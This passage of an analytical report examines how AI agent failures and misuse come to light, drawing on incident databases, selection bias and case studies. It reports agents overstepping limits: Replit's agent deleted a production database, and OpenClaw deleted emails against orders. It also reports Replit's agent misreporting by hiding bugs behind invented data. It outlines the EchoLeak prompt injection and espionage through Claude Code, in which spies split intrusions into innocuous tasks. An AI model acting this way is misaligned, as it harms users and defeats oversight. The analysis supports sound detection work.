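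The rise in 2025 shows how much the mix of cases can affect the median dwell time. The median went up by three days even though companies detected a larger share of intrusions themselves than in 2024. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed, double the share of the year before. The share of intrusions discovered within a week fell only slightly, while more intrusions lasted between a week and six months.

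A longer median can be a sign of progress. Mandiant assigns a case to the year in which it investigates, so an intrusion that began in 2024 and was discovered in 2025 counts toward the 2025 figures. If companies searched their networks more thoroughly and found spies who had been there for a year, the median would rise. Mandiant's figures can't distinguish this from a real decline in companies' ability to notice intruders.

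The oldest intrusions are also hard to date. Kutscher warns that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't see how an intruder got in nearly 400 days earlier. Without those earlier logs, an investigator can't give a reliable starting date and may underestimate the dwell time by counting from the earliest surviving trace.

Log expiry probably doesn't explain why Meta dates the start of the Instagram breach to 17 April, although 404 Media says Telegram users were already discussing the method in March. On 31 May, even a company that kept logs for 90 days could have looked back to 2 March, so expiry would not have hidden misuse from late March. Meta may have had other gaps in its records, such as logs that didn't show which email address a user had supplied.

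### How slow was Meta?

The attack on Meta was discovered after 44 days, which is about three times Mandiant's overall median and well above the 25-day median for intrusions that outsiders reported. It is also about a third of the median for espionage and a quarter of IBM's mean. Mandiant is the better comparison because it counts only attacks, and because its dwell time, like Meta's 44 days, runs from the start of the attack to its discovery.

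Even this comparison is rough, because all of these averages leave out breaches that nobody has discovered. Suppose the slowest of the nine companies in the example had still not noticed its breach at the time of the survey. The researchers would have data from only eight companies, with a median of 12.5 days and a mean of 110. The mean would be 73 days lower because the slowest company was missing. If other operators have agents with flaws as serious as Meta's and have not yet found them, Meta's 44 days could be quick by comparison.

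The unit of measurement also fits the Instagram case badly. Mandiant and IBM count breached organisations, so an intrusion is one case however many customers it affects. The takeovers affected up to 20,225 people, and the thieves did not need to enter Meta's internal network to reach them. If Meta had been a Mandiant client, the takeovers would have counted as one case with a dwell time of 44 days, if Mandiant treated them as an intrusion at all. That figure would have been the same for a user who lost an account on 17 April and one who lost it on 30 May.

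The 44-day delay is in one respect harder to excuse than the same delay in a network intrusion. A spy in a company's network tries to change as little as possible, so the company may get only a handful of chances to detect the intrusion. Each Instagram takeover, however, changed a password and could lock out the owner, who was then in a position to notice, so Meta had a new chance to detect the misuse with each account the thieves took.

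There is also little evidence on whether breaches involving AI take more or less time to discover. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", so its median is almost no evidence about agent misuse. IBM's sample has more relevant cases. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five organisations had a breach of an AI model or application, compared with 13% in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Most of the one in five lacked proper access controls for AI. But the mean of 183 days covers the whole sample, and the AI category includes attacks that extract a model's training data as well as misuse of its tools.

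Mandiant has no category for complaints from customers, whether famous or ordinary, but a complaint would presumably count as notification by an outsider if it was the breached company's first evidence.

On that assumption, Mandiant's split puts a rough ceiling on how often prominent victims could have been the first to alert its clients. Outsiders gave the first notice in 34% of cases, but they also include the police, security firms and anyone else who passed on a warning. Prominent victims must therefore account for less than 34% of discoveries, and probably far less. The ceiling would be too low if companies sometimes recorded such cases as their own discoveries, for example when a celebrity's complaint led an engineer to check the logs and the company credited the engineer. It also applies only to break-ins at companies that hired Mandiant, which may be discovered quite differently from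 the misuse of a support agent that serves the public.

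## What can AI incident records tell us about who noticed first?

We can learn little from Mandiant's figures about famous victims or AI agents. Public records of AI failures look more promising for testing the hypothesis about fame because they often name the victims, but their compilers work mostly from news reports. The records therefore usually omit failures that nobody wrote about, and journalists have more reason to write about a failure when the victim is famous.

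### How the records are built

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which depends on people to send in articles and other documents. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) counts an event as an incident if an AI system allegedly played a part in harming people, property or the environment, or came close to doing so. Editors look for a specific event, at least one supporting source, and a harm that would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system. They don't rule on whether each allegation is true.

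*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named people made 84% of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database (AIID) had received by spring 2026. Most of them find incidents by reading articles, so the database largely reflects what they happen to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. Another model then writes a summary from three articles, chosen with a preference for highly ranked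 outlets.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a public repository that also covers broader disputes, such as misleading marketing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which requires an event "that becomes public". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by risk, cause and severity. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so a failure that appears in both it and the AIID is only one piece of evidence.

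| Record | What it admits | Main source | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | News articles from contributors | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Events in which AI led to harm or plausibly could | News articles from Event Registry | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Public events that cause or could cause harm | News, legal and regulatory reports | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |
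| MIT tracker | Incidents in the AIID | The AIID | 1,600 incidents in November 2026 |

The AIAAIC count comes from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) and is too old to compare fairly with the others.

The OECD monitor lists about six times as many incidents as the AIID, but the difference in the number of distinct failures is smaller. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

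### What the entries leave out

The AIID has no standard field for who discovered an incident. Editors enter the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties, the systems involved and a single incident date, which should be the day of the harmful event or, for a longer episode, the day harm first occurred. If neither is known, they may use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report. Atherton and McGregor warn that an incident and its discovery can be months or years apart, but an editor who knows the discovery date can record it only in an optional note. The AIID's *List of taxonomies* shows three further classification schemes, whose main fields cover matters such as sector, technical failure and intent.

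The field for harmed parties is more useful, but it treats famous and ordinary people differently. The guide tells editors to enter a group first, such as "elderly scam victims", and to leave out the name of a private person whose identity adds nothing. A politician impersonated with AI is named. This protects privacy, but a researcher who counts the named victims will find mostly prominent ones, even in incidents that mainly harmed others.

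OECD's entries list the type of harm, its severity, the country and the affected stakeholders. The stakeholder categories are broad, such as "consumers" and "business", so a film star and an unknown customer can fall into the same one. MIT's tracker has a "timing" field, but it shows whether a failure occurred before or after the system was deployed. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of these databases, lists only a year for the date of an incident in AIAAIC, which is too coarse to measure a delay of 44 days.

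Studies that combine the databases have the same gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on OECD, AIAAIC and AIID records to study 1,331 incidents involving children. It found that every case came through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that none included a child's own account. The study did not record which kind of third party each case came through.

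### How the databases recorded the Instagram case

The AI Incident Database's entry on the Instagram takeovers, *Incident 1510*, has "High-Profile Instagram Accounts" in its title and gives an approximate date of 31 May 2026. Meta told Maine in a filing that the breach began on 17 April. The database's own rules would favour that date as the one when harm first occurred. In late August, two months after Meta formally notified users, the entry still had the later date. A researcher relying on it would conclude that 404 Media reported the misuse one day after it began, when the gap was at least 45 days.

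The entry names Barack Obama, John Bentivegna, Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong among the harmed parties. It groups everyone else as "Instagram users" or "Meta users" and omits the 20,225 people in Meta's filing. It also lists the Obama White House account as a reported target, although Meta denies that the hackers used the support assistant to get into it.

OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) dates the event to 1 June and likewise stresses "high-profile accounts, including those of public figures and brands", but gives no starting date or number of victims. This is partly because a language model writes the summary when the event enters the OECD's monitor, and later articles can be added for only four days. Meta didn't write to the state attorneys general until 5 June, so news of the 20,225 people probably came too late to be added. The monitor may have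 treated that news as a separate event, if it picked it up at all.

Someone who knew the case only from these two entries would think it was an attack on celebrities and brands. Neither entry shows who alerted Meta, so the case's title alone isn't enough to count it as a discovery through prominent victims.

### How publicity changes the proportions

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because only some cases enter the data. To see how large it can be, suppose that people eventually discover 10,000 incidents of agent misuse, 1% of them with a prominent victim. Suppose also that journalists report 90% of the incidents with a prominent victim and 2% of the others, and that a database collects everything they report.

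| | Actual incidents | Share reported | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a prominent victim | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| With ordinary victims only | 9,900 | 2% | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 288 |

Prominent victims appear in 90 of the 288 recorded incidents, or about 31%, although they were involved in only 1% of the actual ones. In general, if *p* is the true share of incidents with a prominent victim, *a* is the reporting rate for those incidents and *b* is the rate for the rest, then:

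share in the database = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The result depends on *p* and on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 45 in this example. If journalists reported a tenth as many incidents of each kind, the database would shrink to about 29 entries, but 31% of them would still involve prominent victims. Collecting more incidents from the same kinds of source therefore doesn't remove the distortion.

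The calculation also works in reverse, from the recorded share to the true one. If 31% of the incidents in a database have a prominent victim, the true share is also 31% when journalists are equally likely to report both kinds of incident. It is 8% when they are five times as likely to report the prominent cases, and 1% when they are 45 times as likely. Without an estimate of this ratio, we can learn very little about the true share from the recorded one.

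Small advantages can multiply into a ratio as large as 45. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a failure must pass through to reach a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record that survives and bring it to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If a prominent victim's case is twice as likely to get through each of the first five stages, it is 32 times as likely to get through all five. Many of the Instagram cases would have failed at the second stage, because a locked-out user could not see that the support assistant was responsible.

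Repeated coverage can make the distortion worse. Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about one event often appear months apart, so the OECD monitor may record it as several entries. If each of the 90 prominent cases in the example had three entries and the others had one each, prominent cases would make up 58% of the entries.

Larger incidents are more likely to include a prominent victim by chance. If one person in 1,000 is prominent and attackers choose victims at random, an incident with ten victims has about a 1% chance of including a prominent person, while one with 1,000 victims has a 63% chance. Large incidents are also easier to notice for other reasons, such as the number of complaints, so the presence of a prominent victim in a large incident is weak evidence that their prominence led to its discovery.

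The AIID's rules create a different bias, against failures that operators catch early. Atherton and McGregor advise editors that an event usually isn't a near harm if the system's own safeguard contained it. Security demonstrations that lead to no real attack normally count as "issues" rather than incidents. If the energy supplier in the earlier example had blocked the first attempt to redirect a refund, the AIID would probably not have recorded it as an incident. The AIID therefore can't show that monitoring rarely works, because many of the failures that monitoring catches don't qualify as incidents.

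### What research has found about under-reporting

Research from 2025 and 2026 consistently finds that these databases miss many incidents, but it gives no reporting rates for prominent and ordinary victims. Mengesha and colleagues come closest to describing the difference. They judge that a case is most likely to be included when the harm is sudden and clearly due to AI and the victims are English-speaking, "well-resourced" and "vocal". This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but its description of the victims closely matches the definition of a prominent victim.

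The operator's fame also affects which incidents get recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The takeovers of Instagram accounts would have made news even if no White House account had been among them, because Meta owns Instagram. The same flaw at a regional energy supplier might get no coverage without a famous victim, and perhaps none even with one. To isolate the effect of a victim's fame, an analyst has to compare cases at similarly prominent operators.

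*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that media reports favour surprising or controversial incidents, and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of those to the AIID. It also cautions against measuring media attention by the number of reports attached to an entry. The Instagram entry, for example, had two reports in August despite coverage by Reuters, Krebs on Security, Engadget and many others.

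Bias may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the AIID receives more reports when AI attracts more public attention, but that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, the first theft through a support agent may be reported whoever the victim is, but later thefts of the same kind may be reported only if the victim is prominent. The share of prominent victims in the database could then rise even if attackers' choice of victims didn't change. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that coverage of some themes grows while coverage of others fades or fluctuates, though this could reflect changes in the incidents as well as in journalists' interest.

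Estimates of the missing incidents have to draw on other sources. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's published figures on sensitive conversations with estimates of how many people in the United States use chatbots. They estimated that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AIID had 12 matching entries for that year, some of which covered many conversations. Most of the 4 million conversations probably led to no injury that a journalist could have reported, so comparing the two figures doesn't show what share of injuries are reported. The estimate was possible only because an operator had published data on ordinary use.

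Operators' internal records can also show who noticed a failure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents, while automated monitors detected the rest. For other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many used monitors adapted from older kinds of services, which may explain part of the gap.

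These incidents did not need press coverage to enter the data, so the figures avoid the worst of the selection effect. They suggest that automated monitoring finds most known technical failures in such services. They can't be applied to agent misuse, because a service that stops responding is much easier to detect automatically than a password reset that looks valid. The 38.3% figure also combines customers with the operator's own engineers, so it doesn't show how often a victim noticed first.

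### How drug safety measures what it misses

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They rely on doctors, nurses and pharmacists to report suspected side effects, and many don't. Here, though, researchers have measured the shortfall by comparing voluntary reports with active monitoring. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir (2006), which estimated that 94% of reactions went unreported.

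Severe harm can go unreported too. In a Canadian study described in the same article, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but reporting rates for serious harm can evidently vary more than tenfold. This makes it more plausible that reporting rates also differ widely between prominent and ordinary victims of agent misuse.

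Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, made such a measurement for two kinds of eye drops. They compared the number of voluntary reports of adverse reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them.

An operator could do the same with an agent. It could pick 10,000 password resets at random and ask the account owners, through a contact method on file before the reset, whether they had requested them. If 50 had not, and the support desk normally received three complaints about unauthorised resets for every 10,000, the desk would be missing 94% of the cases. The operator could also calculate the rate separately for prominent and ordinary users. That would provide the ratio missing from the public databases, at least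 for complaints to that operator.

Operators can discover a failure even when few victims report it. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that voluntary reports can reveal rare reactions that clinical trials missed. If 6% of the 20,225 people in Meta's filing had complained, Meta would have received about 1,200 complaints. Even if nine in ten takeovers happened on the final weekend, about 120 complaints would have arrived in the six weeks before it. These figures are only illustrative, since a person locked out of an account has more reason to complain than a busy doctor has to file a form. But they suggest that reports from a small minority of victims can be enough, provided somebody compares them.

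### What a report on an agent incident should contain

News reports usually lack the evidence needed to explain why an agent failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that investigators should have three kinds of information:

- activity logs, which include the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the time of each step
- details of the system, such as the exact version of the model and recent changes to the surrounding software
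- details of the tools, including what they allowed the agent to do, how it gained access and what state they were in before and after

Logs can contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted extracts and that companies keep the full logs for investigators. For the Instagram case, a record of the account's state before and after each reset would be especially valuable because it would show which email address the owner had registered and which one the attacker supplied.

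Such logs would also help establish when the first misuse happened, if the company kept them long enough. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days as an example of limited retention, and suggest longer storage for riskier uses.

However, the proposal concerns the causes of incidents, so a report could follow all of its recommendations and still leave out who noticed first. An agent's log can show that it sent a code to a stranger on 17 April, but not that the account's owner complained on 18 April or that a researcher emailed the company in May. That evidence is in support tickets, bug reports and staff messages.

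### From examples to a share

The public records are still useful for finding cases. One well-documented counterexample is enough to refute the hypothesis that agent misuse comes to light *only* when it affects somebody prominent. Researchers can use the records to find such counterexamples, and cases where misuse did come to light because the victim was famous, although the evidence of how the misuse was discovered will usually have to come from the underlying documents. The records can't show whether misuse comes to light *mainly* through prominent victims, because they can't provide the share of cases discovered that way.

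To estimate that share, the databases would need several more fields:

| Field | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Start of misuse | The first known date, marked as known, estimated or unknown |
| First signal | The date of the first complaint, alarm or tip, and who raised it |
| Recognition | The date somebody identified the common cause, and whether that was the operator, an outside party, the attacker or a victim |
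| Victims | The total number and the number who were prominent |
| Role of prominent victims | Whether a prominent victim's loss led to the recognition |
| Route into the database | A news story, an official filing, or a report from the operator or a victim |

Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's template for serious AI incidents already has separate dates for an incident's start, end and detection, but doesn't define them precisely. They also mention the option of marking dates as known, estimated or unknown.

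Better fields would describe the recorded incidents accurately but wouldn't add the missing ones. Researchers would also need a sample that doesn't depend on publicity, such as every confirmed case of misuse at a group of operators, whether or not it became public. They could then check which of these cases appear in the databases, estimate the reporting rates and correct for them. In the example with 288 entries, dividing the 90 prominent cases by their reporting rate of 0.9 and the 198 others by theirs of 0.02 gives the original 100 and 9,900. If a prominent victim's loss had led to the discovery in 45 of the 90 cases, the same correction would give 50 such discoveries among 10,000 incidents, or 0.5%, compared with 45 among 288, or 16%, without the correction.

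## Which other agent failures surfaced through prominent victims, and which did not?

The Instagram takeovers are a single case, and Meta has not said publicly what alerted it. Eight other failures allow a comparison. Each has a dated public account, and they vary in what went wrong, who was harmed and who noticed. Because the cases were chosen deliberately, a percentage calculated from these nine would be meaningless.

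Only the Instagram takeovers clearly fit the definition of agent misuse, though the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance may fit it too. The other cases include mistakes that involved no attacker, a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, a theft of an agent's credentials and an attack by spies who ran the agent themselves. The Twitter takeovers of July 2020 involved no AI agent, but they are a precedent because the attackers used the tools of human support staff to do much the same thing as the Instagram thieves.

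In the table, the time to a fix runs from the first recognition of the failure.

| Case | Kind of failure | Start | First recognition | Detection source | Victims | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter takeovers | Misuse of staff support tools | 14 July 2020 | 15 July 2020 | Unclear; scam posts made it obvious | 130 accounts targeted, many of them prominent | Over the same day |
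| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Flaw with no known misuse | Unknown | January 2025 | Outside researchers | None known | About five months |
| Replit's coding agent | Mistake | By 18 July 2025 | By 18 July 2025 | The victim | Jason Lemkin, prominent | First changes within about two days |
| Drift chat agent | Theft of access tokens | 8 August 2025, after an earlier intrusion | 20 August 2025 | The operator, by its own account | Possibly more than 700 organisations | Same day for some tokens, eight days or more for others |
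| Espionage with Claude Code | Attack through a provider's model | Not published | Mid-September 2025 | The model's provider | About 30 targets, some prominent | Account bans over ten days |
| OpenClaw email agent | Mistake | February 2026 | While it happened | The victim | Summer Yue, a borderline case | Unclear |
| Meta's internal agent | Mistake | March 2026 | Within about two hours | Unclear | Meta and its users; no known misuse of data | Within the same two hours |
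| Instagram takeovers | Agent misuse | 17 April 2026 or earlier | 31 May 2026 | Unclear | Up to 20,225 people, a few of them prominent | Same day, according to Meta |
| Binance theft | Intrusion that used an internal AI tool | June 2026; AI tool used on 20 October | 29 October 2026 | The operator, by its own account | Binance, prominent | About four hours |

### Twitter's support tools in 2020

The Twitter attackers gained access to the company's account support tools by phoning employees and deceiving them. According to SecurityWeek's summary of an investigation by the New York Department of Financial Services, they used these tools to change the email addresses and login details of other people's accounts. They targeted 130 accounts and changed the passwords of 45. The attack started on 14 July and ended the next day, when accounts including those of Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Barack Obama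 and Jeff Bezos advertised a cryptocurrency scam.

Of the nine cases, this is the clearest example of a failure that became obvious through famous victims. However, the attackers drew attention to it themselves. Their scam needed readers who would send money, so they had to post from accounts with large audiences. If they had only read the same people's private messages, the attack could have lasted longer.

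Some prominent victims could also limit the damage. According to Duo, the financial companies Coinbase, Gemini and Square blocked payments to the attackers' addresses within 40 minutes of losing their own Twitter accounts. They stopped about 6,000 transfers worth $1.35 million in total, after customers had already sent about $22,000. They could do this because they ran payment systems that could refuse an address. A film star with a larger audience could have warned people but could not have blocked transfers. The three companies still could not fix the security flaw at Twitter.

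The precedent shows that attackers don't need an AI agent to take over accounts through customer support, but the AI agent may have increased the scale. An average of up to 460 people a day lost Instagram accounts, about ten times the number of passwords changed in the whole Twitter attack. The Twitter attackers also had to fool employees, any of whom might have become suspicious and reported the call, while the thieves who used Meta's assistant didn't face that obstacle.

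### Users who watched the damage happen

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent writes and runs software for customers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was 
using it in a 12-day experiment when the agent deleted data from the production database, the live one that the finished software uses. Lemkin complained about the agent on X on 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a reply on 20 July, quoted by NDTV, "We saw Jason's post." He called the deletion "unacceptable", promised a refund and a review, and said staff had worked over the weekend on a fix.

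Lemkin was working with the agent and would have noticed the missing data even without an audience. His fame may have mattered in how the company found out. Masad's reply is the most direct evidence in any of the nine cases that a prominent user's public complaint reached the operator and prompted a change. But Replit may already have seen the deletion in its own logs, and less well-known customers may have lost data in the same way and complained without result. Replit's support tickets from the months before could show whether they had.

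Lemkin also had trouble finding out from the agent what had happened. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him it could not restore the database to an earlier state, but he then recovered the data manually. NDTV reports his complaint that the agent had also hidden bugs behind invented data and false reports. A user with less technical experience might believe an agent's false account and accept that the data are gone, or not realise that anything is wrong.

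Replit's main remedy was to start automatically separating the development database, where an agent can experiment, from the production database. An agent that ignores an instruction can then destroy only the test data, so the remedy does not depend on the agent becoming more honest. Masad also announced better tools for undoing changes and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

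The OpenClaw case resembles Replit's, except that the victim ran the agent. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets people connect an AI agent to their own accounts. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, connected it to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began to delete messages anyway. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 23 February 2026 and reports that the agent "attempted" to delete emails despite orders to stop. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue describing how she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox".

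Yue suggested that the inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In context compaction, the software around a language model compresses earlier text from a long session to make room in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The instruction to ask first was probably lost in the compression. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but was not sure whether one had remained.

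Yue is a doubtful example of a prominent victim. Fortune reports that Yue had a modest social media following and was not Meta's most famous employee, but became its most talked-about one for a day. The story attracted journalists because Yue worked on AI safety and had lost control of an AI agent, so much of Yue's prominence came from the incident. Prominence has to be judged by the victim's position beforehand, because judging it from the news coverage would mistake an effect of the publicity for its cause. Before the incident, Yue had no large audience but held a senior job at a famous company, which may have made it easier to reach the press.

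Even if Yue was prominent, the case is poor evidence that operators overlook ordinary victims. Yue had deployed the agent, could see what it was doing, and was also its victim, so there was no separate operator who could have ignored a complaint.

### A flaw that researchers found first

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. An outsider could send text containing hidden instructions, and when Copilot later retrieved that text, it could leak other information it had access to. According to The Decoder, the attack required no action by the victim, who never saw the instructions. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

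Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft issued a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Aim withheld its findings until Microsoft had dealt with them, then published them on 11 June. Microsoft reported that no attacker had exploited the flaw and no customer had been affected.

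EchoLeak therefore shows that a failure can surface without harming someone well known. Researchers who were looking for the flaw found it before it had any known victim. Microsoft's assurance that nobody exploited it is harder to check from outside. A successful attack would have copied information and left the original in place, so a victim would have seen nothing to report. The assurance depends on how complete Microsoft's logs are and how well it searched them. Even if an attack did happen, it played no part in the discovery.

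Microsoft took about five months to resolve a problem that experts had reported privately, whereas Replit started changing its product within two days of a public complaint. Publicity may have helped Replit's customers, but the two cases are too different to show how much. Microsoft's five months cover the whole fix, while Replit had only begun its fix after two days. Separating two databases is also well-understood engineering, and Microsoft was dealing with what Aim presented as the first attack of its kind.

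### Thefts that the victims could not see

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which runs Drift, connected it to clients' other systems through access tokens, which let one program into another without a password. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to enter the clients' databases at Salesforce, which stores records of customers and sales. They didn't need to talk to the agent, so testing how Drift responded to malicious messages would not have made a company any safer.

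Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, date the thefts from 8 to at least 18 August 2025 in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Salesloft's notice of that day, "we detected a security issue in the Drift application", and points out that it did not disclose the token theft.

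Salesloft at first believed that only clients who used Drift with Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to enter a very small number of Google accounts on 9 August. They advised every client to treat any token stored in Drift as compromised. Detection took 12 days if counted to when Salesloft noticed a problem, but 20 days if counted to when investigators understood its full extent. A client who relied on the first notice could have left stolen tokens in use for another eight days.

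The start date also moved earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that Mandiant later found the intruders had been in Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing source code, at some time between March and June. If they got in during March, Salesloft took about 140 to 170 days to discover them. The 12-day figure measures only how long the final theft went unnoticed.

The thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hackers steal data from Salesforce instances in widespread campaign* (2025). Salesloft had over 5,000 customers, including large companies, so some of the victims were presumably well-known brands with their own security teams. None of the published accounts credits a victim with the discovery. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft had to notify the affected organisations, which suggests that many didn't know about the thefts.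 The thieves deleted their database queries from the list of jobs, but the logs survived, so a client who knew what to look for could still confirm the theft.

Salesloft said it "detected" the issue, but Salesforce or a client may have alerted it first. Meta's statement that it "discovered" the Instagram flaw is equally vague. The Salesloft case is good evidence that famous companies can lose data without noticing, but weaker evidence that Salesloft's monitoring worked.

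From 28 August, members of a Telegram channel that soon had nearly 40,000 subscribers claimed responsibility for the theft. Austin Larsen told Krebs on Security that their knowledge seemed to come only from public reporting. They first made the claim eight days after Salesloft's notice, so it could not have led to the discovery. An analyst who saw the claim but not the dates might have recorded the attacker as the detection source.

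Binance noticed the theft of its money much faster, though it had missed most of the preparation. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* summarises the company's preliminary reconstruction. In June 2026, an engineer setting up an AI coding assistant installed a tampered version of another program. Binance spotted the suspicious activity, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer and several colleagues did. In September they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview, and its programming task installed malicious software.

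On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to get into the working environments of two more engineers. There they found a token that let them run software on Binance's systems. On 29 October, they reached the service that approves transactions. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five of the exchange's wallets.

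An operator can recognise a failure quickly and still lose a great deal before containing it. Binance says it identified the abnormal transfers and suspended withdrawals. The theft continued because the attackers had used a feature of the Ethereum network to give themselves authority to move funds outside the normal withdrawal system. Binance had to develop a way to cancel that authority, and the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56.

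Nobody appears to have noticed the use of the AI tool for nine days, until the money moved. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports an expert's view that Binance's tools became part of the attack. If the tool let the attackers into the other engineers' environments with permissions that the second engineer lacked, it was a confused deputy, and this was agent misuse. If it only helped the attackers search places they could already enter, it was a useful tool in an ordinary break-in. The public summary doesn't show which happened, though Binance rebuilt the tool afterwards.

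Binance noticed the transfers because it was watching its own wallets, and a small exchange with the same alarms could have seen them too. Counting the case as a discovery through a prominent victim would therefore be misleading, even though the victim was famous. The earlier detection in June is a better test of Binance's monitoring. The company caught the intrusion then but treated it as a problem with one computer, much as a support desk might treat a stolen account as one customer's problem.

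### Failures noticed by providers and employers

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how spies had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to carry out intrusions. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people approved the main steps.

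The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including major technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Many of the targets were prominent, but Anthropic does not credit any of them with reporting the attack. It attributes the detection in mid-September to the attack's "sustained nature". At its peak, the campaign generated thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could have typed them. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

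Anthropic had requests from the whole campaign in one place, so it could see a pattern that was hidden from each target. A bank under attack could examine traffic on its own network, but had no way to know that the same group was directing the same model against a chemical manufacturer. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have had the requests, and discovery would have depended on the targets or their security firms.

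Anthropic did not publish the campaign's starting date, so we don't know how quickly the monitoring detected it. The company acknowledged that the spies went unnoticed long enough to launch their campaign. Some had apparently passed access to other teams for continued use, so banning the accounts may not have removed the spies from every network they had entered.

Meta's internal incident of March 2026 involved no attacker and no famous victim. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* explains that an engineer asked an agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without permission. A second employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours, unauthorised staff could access systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.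 The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the access, and *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports Meta's statement that no data left the company.

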